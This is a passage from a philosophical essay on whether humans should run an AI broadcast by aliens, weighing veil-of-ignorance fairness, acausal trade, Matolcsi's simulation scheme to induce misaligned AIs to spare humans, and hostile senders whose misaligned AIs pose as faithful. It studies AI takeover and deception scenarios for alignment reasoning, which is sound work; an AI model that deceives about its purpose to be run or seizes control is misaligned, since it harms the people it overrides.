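The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to Rawls with a story about a painting. Suppose that on Monday you would have sold me your painting for $100, because neither of us knew what it was worth. On Tuesday you discover that it is a masterpiece. I can't demand on Wednesday that you sell it to me for $100 just because you would have agreed on Monday. Likewise, humans might have traded their region for a small chance of owning a hundred others if somebody had offered them the trade before they knew their position, but nobody did.

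The best reply is that the veil is a check on special pleading, like Harsanyi's test for the rich man, rather than a contract. Humans who had aligned their AI and broadcast it to a hundred civilisations that were about to destroy themselves would probably think it a terrible waste if all hundred refused to run it. Someone who would think so as a sender but defends refusal as a receiver has to point to some difference between the cases other than which side they are on.

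The receiver loses its home, while the sender only fails to gain another one. This difference may matter, because many people think that taking something from someone is worse than failing to give them something. The objection is strong if the receiver would otherwise keep its home, but much weaker if the receiver's own AI is about to take it.

Christiano has put the moral idea in more ordinary terms elsewhere. He finds the golden rule very compelling, and not just because kindness tends to be repaid. He wants to help those suffering in abject poverty or on factory farms, even though they have little to offer him, largely because he would want their help if their situations were reversed. He feels similarly about aliens, and would be uneasy if the people of Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons that he would object to one country cheating another.

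He applied this to the question of which AIs humans should be willing to create. If alignment is hard, he wrote, humans' relationship to an AI with alien goals is roughly like their relationship to aliens, except that humans have all the power because they got here first. A "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand over control to such an AI rather than risk extinction or an AI that nobody would be happy with. The people who receive an alien program also have all the power, because its makers can do nothing on Earth until somebody runs it.

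Christiano would find the argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as we do, but he thought there were almost certainly differences, which made the situation very confusing. He also saw handing over the universe as a plan B. He thought humans should strongly prefer an aligned AI of their own to an alien successor that was probably good, because an aligned AI would leave them free to think for longer before doing anything irreversible.

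The golden rule also doesn't usually require giving away a planet. Carlsmith thinks that being nice to those with different values means giving their preferences some weight for their own sake. In his view, we should treat them with respect, help them on their own terms when we lose little by it, and try to be the sort of agents whom aliens wouldn't fear if they discovered they were about to create us. He would mostly leave a civilisation of peaceful paperclip makers alone, and by the same reasoning, aliens who could put our region to better use should leave it to us. A defender of Christiano can answer that a civilisation that really is about to lose everything gives up little by handing over its planet.

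Some people have a more radical reason to feel bound. *How the veil of ignorance grounds sentientism* defends the veil as a "useful and mostly accurate description of reality" under certain theories of personal identity. If no deep fact makes me this being rather than another, I learn less than I thought by discovering that I am a receiver. Somebody who accepts this can feel bound without imagining an agreement. But most people believe that there is such a fact and that they have only one life.

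Real ignorance can also give us some reason to choose impartially. *The singularity is a veil of ignorance* argues that the more AI changes the world, the less we can predict our future position from our present one, and the more we should expect something like an average life. In the extreme case, we would know nothing about where we would end up, so even selfish people would have a reason to make life decent for everyone. People buy health insurance for the same reason, before they know who will fall ill.

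Humanity is in a somewhat similar position now. It has received no message, and it might one day succeed and become a sender, so it could adopt a rule while it could still end up in either role. But insurance works because the company pays out, whereas if humans promised today to run any program that was probably faithful, no distant civilisation would hear about it or run ours in return. The promise could benefit us only if our choice was connected with theirs in some way that didn't need a message.

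### Comparing their gains with ours

In the example, a successful region was worth the same to whoever succeeded. Without some such assumption, a party behind Harsanyi's veil can't calculate an average. It has to know how much better off the ant queen is with one more region, on the same scale that measures how much worse off humans are without it. Rawls's parties only have to compare positions to find which is worst.

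Many economists refuse to compare one person's gain with another's, even when both are human. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng argues that such comparisons are possible and that we can't answer questions about equality without them. He uses the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If each such increase counts the same for everyone, we can compare two people's gains by counting these increases.

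We could in principle count steps for aliens who feel happiness, though nobody could do it from a radio message. The method wouldn't work for aliens who feel nothing, and Soares thinks few advanced species are conscious. Even for a conscious civilisation, it would miss goals that aren't about feelings. Humans want some things they don't expect to enjoy, such as justice for people who died long ago.

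Harsanyi argued in his second paper that whether the weights on different people's utilities have an objective basis, or are only value judgements, depends on how much we know about those people. I have evidence for my guess that a broken leg hurts my neighbour about as much as it would hurt me, because I know a good deal about how his mind works. A receiver knows at most what the senders chose to include in their message.

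One way round this is to give every civilisation the same scale, with 0 for the worst outcome it could face and 1 for the best. This can reverse the result, even though it seems fair. Suppose the sender wants all 101 regions and values them equally, while each receiver would be fully content with its own. A receiver scores 1 when it succeeds at home, but the sender scores 1 only when it gets everything. Running the program then gives an average of 0.006, and refusing gives 0.198. When every civilisation wanted as much space as it could get, the figures were 0.6 for running it and 0.204 for refusing. The chances of success are the same in both cases. The result changes because the receivers want less space and because the scale gives a modest civilisation's contentment as much weight as a greedy one's.

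Rawls avoided comparing people's satisfactions by comparing their primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful to people whatever else they want. The equivalents for civilisations might be space, energy and safety from attack, which a receiver could estimate fairly well without understanding alien minds. But by this measure, a receiver that runs the program gives up nearly everything it has, so a rule that protects the worst position would allow running the program only if the receiver was going to lose those things anyway.

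The best defence of treating all successes alike is that we don't know whether the aliens would gain more or less from a region than we would, so 1 is a natural guess for the ratio of their gain to ours. I think this is reasonable for a species with needs and a history somewhat like ours, but it is much less convincing when all we know about the senders is that they have a powerful transmitter.

### Who stands behind the veil

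Christiano spoke of being "in their place", where "their" referred to aliens who had built an AI. On that basis, the example assigned one place to each civilisation and none to anybody else. Other ways of assigning places lead to very different answers.

Suppose that every failure, whether the sender's or a receiver's, produces a misaligned AI that gets what it wants from the region, and that behind the veil we might turn out to be one of these AIs. If every success counts alike, somebody succeeds in all 101 regions whatever the receivers do, so running the program gains nothing. If value instead grows with the square root of the number of regions a winner holds, refusing leaves 101 winners with a total value of 101, while running the program leaves a single winner with about 10. Including misaligned AIs behind the veil therefore gives no support to Christiano's argument and may count strongly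 against it.

One reason to exclude a misaligned human-built AI is that it doesn't exist yet, and we needn't be fair to somebody we could decline to create. This reason doesn't exclude the sender's AI, which already exists, even if it is unfaithful. If it has a place and the AIs not yet built don't, running the program gives 101 certain successes, against 21 expected ones if everyone refuses. Humans would then have a strong reason to hand the Earth to an alien paperclip maximiser because somebody had already built it. This is hard to believe, which suggests that something other than existence should decide who gets a place.

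Carlsmith explains that if you dislike imposing your own arbitrary will on the universe, you may be tempted to act on a compromise between all the wills there are. He thinks this is less appealing when you consider that the compromise would include paperclip maximisers, sadists and people who might never exist.

Christiano's argument works best if the places we might have occupied belong to evolved species. They resemble us in a way that seems to matter, because they also struggled to survive, built societies and tried to get the future they wanted. It is easier to think "that could have been us" about a species that succeeded than about a misaligned AI, which arose by accident during some species' attempt. But someone could reply that being an ant queen is no easier to imagine than being a machine, and that we are including only those we happen to sympathise with.

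*How the veil of ignorance grounds sentientism* puts every being that can feel behind the veil. This would include a conscious paperclip maximiser but exclude aliens who felt nothing, however much they had achieved. It would also count individuals rather than civilisations. A party with an equal chance of being any sentient creature would be far more likely to become an animal, or one of the countless programs that an AI might run, than a citizen of the civilisation that built the AI. Such a party would care mainly about how the AI treated the minds under its control, and couldn't infer that from the AI's faithfulness to its makers.

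Giving places to individuals rather than civilisations also makes it matter whether we maximise average or total welfare. The same choice maximises both when the number of parties is fixed, as it is with 101 civilisations, but the receivers' choice affects how many people will ever live. If 20 regions and 101 regions are equally full of equally happy people, the average is the same. Someone who maximised the average welfare of those who come to exist would therefore have little reason to fill more of the universe, and Christiano's remark about growing the pie would no longer be persuasive.

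He could restore it by giving places to all the people who might have lived, so that people who never live count as having lost something. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because nobody exists to suffer the loss. He could instead maximise the total directly. That is a respectable moral view, but anyone who holds it already has a reason to care about alien lives and doesn't need the veil.

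### How much the parties forget

If the parties forget only where they live and remember that they have human values, each can imagine being a sender with human goals, and they may well agree that receivers should run the program. But this rule covers only senders who want roughly what humans want. To follow it, a receiver must judge whether this particular sender does, which again requires estimating *v*.

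If they forget their values as well, the rule covers the ant queen too. Harsanyi and Rawls both went this far. Harsanyi wanted the chooser to judge each person's position by that person's own tastes, and Rawls's parties don't know what they will care about. Within one society, this prevents a religious majority from writing its religion into the law. Among civilisations the result is stranger, because the parties must be willing to fill galaxies with something they will find worthless once they remember their own values.

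Christiano's intuition was that the moral value of a civilisation probably doesn't depend on very fine details of its history. He didn't think life would matter less, for example, if it had evolved on planets 10 per cent smaller than ours. One of his readers suggested a more general test for judging what an AI would do. We should ask whether we could imagine wanting it if only inessential facts about us were different, rather than whether we want it now. The reader admitted to having no good answer about which facts are essential.

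The size of our planet surely isn't an essential fact about us. Our taste in music probably isn't either, so we could be glad for aliens who filled their galaxies with sounds we couldn't bear. But it would be very strange to call our horror at torturing children inessential. A party who had forgotten even that horror would have to give a civilisation that enjoyed torturing its children the same consideration as one that loved its children.

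Harsanyi later answered this by excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism and malice, because a morality based on goodwill towards people doesn't require cooperating with their ill will towards others. I think he was right. But somebody has to judge which preferences are antisocial, and humans would do that using human values. The veil can therefore make people fairer between the kinds of future they can respect, but they have to decide without it which kinds those are.

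Christiano recognised that the argument depends on how far back behind the veil one goes. He also wasn't sure whether going back meant setting aside one's own values or keeping them while trying to influence distant agents who have others, and he thought the difference might be only a matter of words. When Wei Dai asked whether the golden rule was about what he valued or how he made decisions, Christiano replied that the intuition came before any clear separation between the two. If decision theory turned out to explain the intuition, he said, it would be weaker evidence that he valued the aliens' success for its own sake.

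## Trading with civilisations we cannot contact

Christiano's second reason for cooperating with aliens is acausal trade. A policy of running alien programs could benefit humans if other civilisations that think as we do adopt it too, and one of them receives a program from our descendants. This is possible even though no distant civilisation would hear about our policy. The argument applies even if humans don't care about aliens, but it relies on an unusual view of what counts as a reason to act.

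### Playing against a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so two players who follow this reasoning get $1 each when they could have had $3.

Now suppose that the other player is an exact copy of you, in another room with the same memories and instructions. If you are a causal decision theorist, you consider only what your choice causes, so you still defect. Your choice can't affect the copy, and you gain $1 or $2 by defecting, depending on what it chooses. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so you both leave with $1.

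An evidential decision theorist also considers what their choice indicates about the copy's choice. The copy will almost certainly do whatever you do, so you should expect $3 if you cooperate and $1 if you defect. The evidential decision theorist therefore cooperates.

Wei Dai reached the same answer by different reasoning in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post that introduced updateless decision theory. He treats a decision-maker as a program that may be running in several places. For each thing it might observe, the program picks the response that gives the best total result across all the places it runs. You and your copy run the same program, so you will both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating gives the better result.

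The other player needn't be an exact copy. If there is an 80 per cent chance that they will choose as you do, you can expect $2.40 from cooperating and $1.80 from defecting. At 60 per cent, the figures are $1.80 and $2.60. Cooperating is better only when the chance of a match is above five in seven, or about 71 per cent.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested this on 20 of his friends and described the results in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*. He asked each friend to choose once whether to cooperate or defect against all the others, with these same payoffs. He hoped they would see that they were all thinking about the same problem, so whatever was rational for one must be rational for everybody. He called this reasoning superrationality. Fourteen defected and won $43 each, and the six who cooperated won $15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have won $57.

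Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, built an account of ethics on similar reasoning in *Good and Real* (2006). He argued that it can make sense to act for the sake of something you don't cause, as long as it would be true if you acted that way. On his view, you have a self-interested reason to treat others as you would want them to treat you, even if they never find out what you did.

### From copies to strangers

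Trade requires partners with different values, each of whom can, with little sacrifice, do something the other would value more.

Imagine two civilisations that can never communicate, one that cares about the welfare of animals and one that loves beautiful paperclips. The animal lovers could make some beautiful paperclips, which would leave them 1 unit worse off and the paperclip lovers 3 units better off. The paperclip lovers could look after some animals, with the same loss to themselves and the same gain to the animal lovers. If both do so, each ends up 2 units better off. The animal lovers have a reason to make the paperclips if doing so adds more than 1/3 to the probability that the paperclip lovers will look after the animals.

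Without any contact, the animal lovers must work out that paperclip lovers exist, what they count as a beautiful paperclip, and that they are reasoning about the animal lovers in the same way. In the usual story, each side simulates the other in a powerful computer. But a simulation of the paperclip lovers would have to include their simulation of the animal lovers, which would include another of the paperclip lovers, and so on without end.

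Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues that reaching agreement through proofs takes much less computation than simulation. If two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates when it can prove that the other will, then both cooperate. This looks circular, but it follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By that theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself, so both programs find the proof they need without simulating anything. Humans have no readable code, so they would have to rely on much looser arguments about how others think.

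Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) describes a way to trade without finding a particular partner. If the universe is big enough, it contains enormous numbers of beings who reason much as we do but want different things. Our deciding to give some weight to their values is evidence that many of them are giving some weight to ours. The beings we help don't have to be the ones who help us. This idea later became known as evidential cooperation in large worlds.

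In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Johannes Treutlein modelled such trade as a bargaining problem in which the bargainers are unsure what the others value and what they can do. He showed that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off. They have to agree on the weights without talking, and he suggested that a standard solution from bargaining theory might be obvious enough for everyone to choose it. In his examples, the gains from cooperating shrink as the bargainers become less confident that the others exist.

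### Paying a sender who has already acted

The sender of an alien program broadcast it long before we existed, having already decided the AI's goals and how it would treat us. Running it will not get us anything more from that sender. Anything we gain in exchange must come from situations in which our descendants send a program and someone else runs it.

When Dai and Christiano discussed whether humans should ever hand over the world to an AI that doesn't share their goals, Dai distinguished two ways such an AI could be a good successor. It could be directly good, because it will do things we value with our part of the universe, or indirectly good, because our handing over control correlates with an AI that does share our goals gaining control somewhere far away. The veil of ignorance and the estimates of *v* concern direct goodness. Acausal trade concerns indirect goodness, and could make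 an alien AI worth running even if we found its future worthless. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about indirect goodness, although he found it hard to draw a line between the two.

The receiver's position resembles a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. A being who predicts people almost perfectly tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the being explains all this and asks you for $100.

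Paying gets you nothing now, because you already know the coin didn't land heads. But before the toss, people who would pay stood to gain $4,950 on average, compared with nothing for people who wouldn't. An updateless decision theorist pays, because paying is part of the best policy. A causal decision theorist keeps the money. An evidential decision theorist normally keeps it too, since they have already seen the coin and paying wouldn't be evidence of any reward.

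A receiver is like somebody who has seen the coin land tails. The planet corresponds to the $100, and the prize to the planets we would have gained from other civilisations if we had been the senders. An updateless receiver might give up the planet even if humanity's only chance of being a sender has been lost, because that possibility still counts in choosing a policy. An evidential receiver has reason to give it up only if the winners actually exist. They probably do in a large enough universe, because somewhere people almost exactly like us will have succeeded and broadcast their AI. The evidential receiver must also care what happens to those people, who are not our descendants in any ordinary sense.

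The comparison with a coin makes the trade look better than it is, because Nesov's predictor is almost never wrong and tells you the exact terms, whereas we don't know what other receivers would do with a program from Earth.

Another puzzle from the same literature is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver who reads faces well will rescue him only if he is going to pay when they reach town. Once there, he could leave without paying. Many people who would refuse the mugger think the hitchhiker should pay. Soares would pay, but he rejects the common idea that he would be honouring a commitment he had made earlier, when he knew less. Unlike a receiver who runs an alien program, the hitchhiker has already benefited by the time he decides whether to pay.

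### When the policy pays

Suppose that humans care only about their own success, and that twice as many regions are twice as good. One civilisation broadcasts its AI to *n* others. As before, *p* is a receiver's chance of succeeding alone and *q* is the chance that the sender's AI is faithful. Let *c* now stand for the share of receivers who will choose as we do, whichever way we choose. The other receivers' choices don't depend on ours.

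Before we know our position, we have one chance in *n* + 1 of being the sender. In that case, if our policy is to run such programs, *cn* receivers also run ours because of the link, and we gain *cnq* regions on average. We have *n* chances in *n* + 1 of being a receiver, and then we give up a chance *p* of keeping our own region. The policy pays if

*cnq* / (*n* + 1) > *np* / (*n* + 1),

which simplifies to

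*cq* > *p*.

If *q* = 0.6, *p* = 0.2, *c* = 0.5 and there are 100 receivers, the sender gains an extra 30 regions. The receivers together give up 20 expected successes, so the policy produces a net gain. If *c* is 0.3 instead, the sender gains only 18 regions and the policy produces a net loss. The number of receivers doesn't affect whether the policy is worthwhile, because having more receivers raises the sender's gain and lowers the chance of being the sender in the same proportion.

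The table gives the smallest *c* at which the policy breaks even.

| Receiver's own chance, *p* | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | impossible | impossible |
| 0.2 | 33% | 67% | impossible |
| 0.05 | 8% | 17% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 3% | 11% |

Receivers who run the program for their own reasons don't count towards *c*. If 40 per cent of receivers would run it whatever we did, and our running it is a sign that 70 per cent will, then *c* is 0.3, because we would have benefited from the first 40 per cent anyway.

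The condition also depends on our continuing to want more space. If the value of space grows as the square root of the number of regions, then with 100 receivers, *q* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, the policy is worthwhile only if *p* is below 3.7 per cent.

Even for people who do want more space, *q* has to be the chance that a *human* AI is faithful in the situations where we are the sender, because the AI is then ours. If that chance is also 0.2, the average gain per receiver is 0.2*c*, which cannot exceed the 0.2 we give up. The policy can produce a net gain only if humans do better in the situations where they send than they expect to do in the one where they receive.

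Whether pessimists about humanity's future should be interested in this trade depends on why they are pessimistic. If humanity has a weakness that aliens lack, the case for running the AI is stronger for a receiver who values alien success for its own sake. But if that weakness lies in human nature, it would ruin us as senders too, and a receiver hoping for something in return would get nothing. The trade suits a civilisation whose trouble comes from bad luck in its present circumstances, such as a race between companies that might easily never have started.

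If *p* is zero, the policy is beneficial with any link, however weak, provided that *q* is above zero. But the trade then moves regions from civilisations that fail to those that succeed. Ordinary insurance does the opposite, moving money from homeowners whose houses are fine to those who have had a fire.

### How much our choice tells us about theirs

Dai's 2018 reply to Christiano was about *c*, though he didn't use the symbol. He found the moral argument weak, and he thought the trade depended on the aliens using updateless decision theory and believing that their decisions were closely enough correlated with ours. If either assumption failed, he thought we would be in trouble. Dai doubted that superintelligent aliens, or their AIs, would see much in common with "barely intelligent primates". He added that they would really be reasoning about a range of species that had only just evolved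 enough intelligence to start building technology.

A serious objection to a bargain with the sender is that a superintelligence's decisions needn't be correlated with ours, even if it can predict us very well. A person can predict that a moth will fly towards a lamp without being any more likely to do the same.

But the condition *cq* > *p* requires a link between us and other receivers, who are also young civilisations with radio telescopes and no powerful AI. They face the same decision, so they are much more like us than the sender is. Dai's first assumption also matters less, because the senders need only broadcast, whatever their motives. Only the receivers must reason in an updateless or evidential way.

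Even so, *c* could be very small. Hofstadter's friends came from one species and mostly from one culture, and he had written to all of them about the same problem, yet fewer than a third cooperated. Any two civilisations probably differ far more than those 20 people did. Whether a species cooperates might depend mostly on how it feels about risk, strangers or its own extinction, and little on its theory of decisions.

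It's also unclear whose choice is supposed to be linked, because humanity doesn't have a single decision procedure. If a committee voted 6 to 5 to run the program, the result might depend on one member's mood, and we could then infer almost nothing from it about what other civilisations would decide. The link would be stronger if the decision followed from a general argument that most thoughtful species discover. A receiver who hoped to trade would therefore want to decide by that kind of argument, and to be confident that the argument had actually determined the decision.

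One participant in a later discussion of such schemes thought that humans weren't yet able to make their choices depend on those of aliens in the way acausal trade requires. He expected our successor, probably a friendly AI, to do any trading, in the worlds where we manage to build one. If he is right, a desperate receiver that needs the trade because it has no AI it can trust can't carry out the trade properly for the same reason. *Acausal Now* argues instead that people could bargain with aliens at today's level of technology, but describes itself as pretty speculative.

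Trying to trade may even be dangerous, because an AI that modelled a hostile superintelligence in enough detail might come under its influence without ever receiving a signal. Arbital's *distant SIs*, from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, points out that an AI built for limited tasks has no known need to think about distant superintelligences ("SIs"). It advises designing the first AI not to think about aliens at all. Christiano commented that he found the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". Arbital acknowledges that the danger doesn't arise for anyone who can't model such a mind. That includes humans for now, but the same inability gives them a poor basis for trading with a distant mind.

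### Refusing to pay

A causal decision theorist rejects the whole calculation, because no choice on Earth can change what other receivers do. The philosopher David Lewis accused evidential decision theorists of managing the news, or choosing the act that would be the best news rather than the one that does the most good. A receiver who gives up a planet to learn that distant strangers are probably generous looks like an extreme example of this.

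The usual answer is that causal decision theorists do badly in cases like the game against a copy, where they predictably leave with $1. They reply that rational people do worse in this game only because of how it is set up, and that anyone who could choose their character beforehand should choose to be a cooperator. But a receiver can't choose beforehand, because it learns its position only when it decodes the message. By then, a causal decision theorist sees only the downside of cooperating.

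Christiano thought he could persuade even a causal decision theorist to be generous. He was discussing a scheme, which he called implausible, for building an AI by simulating the evolution of a civilisation and then letting its people run the real world. A civilisation considering this has little reason to think that it isn't simulated itself. Its simulators may be watching to see whether it would be kind to the people it simulates. If they release civilisations that pass this test, being kind would help cause its own release, which is a benefit that a causal decision theorist would count.

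The same thought could apply to an alien message, since a simulator could easily fake one. If there was a 30 per cent chance that the message was a test, and running the program in the test won us a region of our own, running it would be worth 0.3 to us without any acausal link, which is more than a *p* of 0.2. But simulators might just as well want to find out which civilisations are careful enough to leave strange programs alone. Unless we have reason to think that tests of generosity are more common than tests of caution, the possibility of a test gives us no reason to prefer running the program or leaving it alone. Christiano said he was very unsure where such arguments lead.

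Other people accept evidential or updateless reasoning in the game against a copy but won't follow it this far. Paying the mugger means losing $100 for the sake of an outcome they now know didn't happen. Few people would give up their children's lives for such a reason, and it is hard to call those who refuse irrational. An updateless decision theorist can reply that everyone who reasons this way as a receiver loses the prize as a sender. That is true, but it will persuade only those who already care how they would have done as a sender.

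Humans could avoid part of this difficulty by settling their policy now, before any message arrives. In his conversation with Dai, Christiano considered whether people might need to make moral trades early, while still ignorant of their position. He agreed that waiting would lose some value but tended to think the loss wasn't large.

### Could the winners save the losers?

Acausal trade might also help a failing civilisation, much as insurance would. Humans who aligned their AI, in our own possible future or in some other part of reality, might trade with misaligned AIs elsewhere so that those AIs spare the people under their control. If that worked, failing to align AI would be less terrible, and there would be less reason to risk running an alien program.

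Soares is doubtful, and argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that a superintelligence which cooperates with its equals has no need to be kind to humans, who have nothing comparable to offer. He also argued that humans can't fool it with simulations made with present technology, or get half the universe from it by promising its simulated copies less than half. One critic objected that Soares was attacking an inflated demand, because the hope was for only between a millionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources, which might be enough to keep everyone now living alive and content.

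David Matolcsi (2024) set out a stronger version of the plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humans succeed, they should use a little of their wealth to simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI. The humans then give ten real planets to any misaligned AI that takes over a simulated world but binds itself never to harm the inhabitants and to leave them free on their planet for at least a billion years. It must do so before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real.

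A misaligned AI that takes over the real Earth can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations. Sparing the humans means giving up one planet if its world is real and gaining ten if it is simulated. If the AI only wants as many planets as possible, it should spare them whenever it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above one in eleven. Matolcsi believes this is basically acausal trade, although he finds it easier to think about as a simulation. This approach may also work on an AI that reasons causally, as he thinks the first AI to take over might.

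Soares had raised three objections to a similar proposal. The first was that the winners may be too rare to offer enough in trade. Our success or failure may already be almost settled, so being 20 per cent confident of success doesn't mean that humans succeed in 20 per cent of the branches into which quantum physics may split the world. If victory would take 75 lucky coin tosses at the quantum level, the winning branches have less than one part in 10²² of the weight of the losing ones, and all the matter in them would hardly be enough to secure a single star for the losers. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are nearly that bad. He also sees no reason to count branches from today rather than from 200 years ago, which would include many more histories in which humanity did well.

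The second objection was that the winners wouldn't know which AIs to compensate. One misaligned AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the winners would struggle to work out which of them had killed people in other branches. The simulated version avoids this problem because the winners can see what each simulated AI wants. Without simulations, the answer is that each kind of AI is rare among the losing worlds, but a similarly small share of the winning worlds compensate it, so each still receives more than it gave.

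Soares's third objection was that the winners would do better to keep their planets, because he guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi concedes that the trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, since humans give up several planets in one world to save one in another. But he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, and he would happily give up planets to prevent it. He thinks a small minority of the winners could supply all the planets the trade requires. According to him, Soares grudgingly accepted in the discussion that the plan might work.

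Matolcsi's trade, if it works, weakens only one of the two versions of the argument for running an alien program. For people who mainly want to survive, a misaligned AI no longer means certain death, so the alien program has to offer better odds than before. For people who care about the whole region, the trade changes almost nothing, because the misaligned AI still keeps everything except the Earth.

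Running the program might also remove this protection. The plan depends on the AI being young and still uncertain about its own situation. An AI from an old civilisation may have resolved that uncertainty before its makers sent it, and the humans who simulated Earth's future might not have simulated that particular AI.

### Norms instead of bargains

Critch thinks it is a mistake to search for individual trading partners. He thinks we should instead ask what the whole population of civilisations that reason about one another would approve of, and act on that, since many of them could then reward us together. They could also agree on rules to prevent harm, and refuse to trade with anyone who broke them. He calls the result "acausal normalcy", because he expects the rules to be much more familiar than the bargains in science fiction. He compares the work of finding them to moral philosophy.

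His leading candidate is respect for boundaries. Living things have skins and cell membranes, and societies have fences and borders. A civilisation that had never heard of ours could still think of a rule against crossing a boundary without the consent of whoever is on the other side. Strangers can converge on this rule more easily than on a price in paperclips, because boundaries exist whatever anybody values.

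Such a rule would count against many of the senders discussed so far. An AI that lied about its purpose to get itself run would be crossing a boundary by fraud. A candid one might satisfy the rule if the receivers truly agreed to run it, but a few astronomers who ran the code couldn't consent on behalf of eight billion people. Critch also addresses the worry that acausal reasoning might require a species to give up its own survival. He argues that most species that exist want to exist, so they would not agree to a rule that said they shouldn't. A general duty to hand over one's planet therefore seems unlikely to become a norm among them, though a rule for civilisations that were already lost might have a better chance.

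Dai questioned whether norms would be the outcome. Each civilisation might instead work out what it ultimately wanted and then merge its goals with everyone else's. Readers at a Seattle meetup had earlier been surprised to reach a similar conclusion, that all AIs that trade acausally would behave as if they had the same goals. Critch answered that merging is risky. A partner could exaggerate its desires so that the merged goals favoured it, and the parties would still have to decide how to combine their goals. They would need rules about boundaries before they could merge safely.

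Dai also argues that if humanity is a typical civilisation and is likely to lose control of its AI, most of the participants in this invisible society may be misaligned AIs. They would have a say in its norms, and nobody knows what they would choose. They might well support a rule that receivers should run whatever arrives, since many of them would be senders.

One reader of *acausal normalcy* connected it with evidential cooperation in large worlds and asked who belongs to the cooperating group. He assumed that it includes everyone who honestly tries to find and follow the norms, so exploiters exclude themselves. He added that some civilisations might break the norms out of ignorance, which could rule out norms that would otherwise seem moral. Another reader was not convinced that acausal reasoning leads to anything normal. A civilisation that spent most of its resources on partners it could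 never observe would look very strange to its neighbours.

Critch himself strongly suspects that the norms of acausal society aren't compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey automatically. A receiver therefore can't assume that those norms will lead an alien AI to respect the Earth's boundaries.

### Counting one intuition twice

Many people feel that a decent civilisation would help another if it could. This feeling could support running the program in two ways. It might show that we value the aliens' success for its own sake, which would raise *v*. Or it might be a rough perception that beings who help are likely to live in a universe where others help them, which *c* measures.

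Dai warned Christiano that someone who values aliens directly because of the golden rule, and then also applies updateless decision theory, may count the same consideration twice and end up too "nice", or too certain that they ought to be nice.

A simple version of the sum shows how this could change the decision. Suppose a receiver counts the gains to its own side as a sender and also gives some worth to what a faithful alien AI would do with its region. Leaving aside the effects on everyone else, the policy pays if

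*q*(*c* + *v*) > *p*.

With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.4, the trade alone is worth 0.12, which is too little to justify running the program. With *v* = 0.4, concern for the aliens is also worth 0.12. Together they come to 0.24, so the receiver runs the program, which is correct if the two reasons are separate. But if the receiver cares about the aliens only because it vaguely feels they would do the same for us, it has counted the same 0.12 twice and wrongly risks the planet.

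A reader asked whether people make the same mistake about animals, and suggested that something like it might explain why we care more for our friends and family. We love them and also expect them to help us, and it is very hard to tell how much of the love comes from the expectation.

Christiano accepted most of Dai's point, but he thought there might be some forms of double counting that he would endorse.

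## Cooperating only with those who would do the same

A civilisation that ran every program it received would let anyone with a transmitter take over its planet, including senders who would never have run a program from Earth. It would also give dangerous senders a reason to transmit.

Suppose twelve programs could reach us. Ten come from honest senders, whose AIs are faithful to the civilisations that made them. Two come from hostile senders, misaligned AIs that broadcast copies of themselves in their dead makers' names. If we are equally likely to pick up any of the twelve, *q* is 10/12, or 0.83. A receiver with *p* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.5 needs a *q* of 0.4, so it should run the program. But if young civilisations are known to run whatever arrives, more misaligned AIs will decide that a transmitter is worth the energy. If the number of hostile senders rises from 2 to 30, *q* falls to 10/40,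 or 0.25, and the same receiver should refuse.

### What a predictable policy attracts

This can happen without a distant sender hearing about our policy. The sender only has to guess how civilisations at our stage usually behave, perhaps using records of its own makers' early history. That guess depends on habits shared by thousands of receivers and hardly at all on one receiver's decision. This is awkward for anyone hoping to trade acausally, because the trade works only if many receivers decide as we do, and a sender could then predict all of them at once.

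The number of hostile senders would probably not grow indefinitely. With ten honest senders, *q* falls to 0.4 when there are 15 hostile ones. With more than that, sensible receivers would refuse to run the programs, and broadcasting would stop being worthwhile. The number of hostile senders might therefore settle near 15, where they cancel the whole benefit created by the honest senders and a receiver gains nothing on average by running a program.

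Faithful AIs also have more reason to broadcast when receivers are willing. If the number of honest senders rose from 10 to 30 as well, *q* would be 0.5 and the receiver should still accept. The outcome depends on which kind of sender had been waiting for willing receivers. A misaligned AI with no better use for its energy may already be transmitting at full power in the hope of reaching one careless listener, in which case a more generous policy would attract few new hostile senders.

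The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another over many rounds. *The Early Christian Strategy* reports that COOPERATE-BOT, which always cooperated, was among the losers. The winning strategy was to be nice to those who helped and punish those who did harm. A receiver that runs every message behaves like COOPERATE-BOT, but it can't copy the winner because it won't get a second round to punish anyone.

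### What a condition is worth

Even an entirely truthful sender can exploit a receiver. A civilisation might align its AI and broadcast it everywhere, even though it would have refused to run anyone else's. A receiver who values alien success for its own sake may not mind, but one who ran the AI in the hope of trade has given its planet to a civilisation that was never going to reciprocate.

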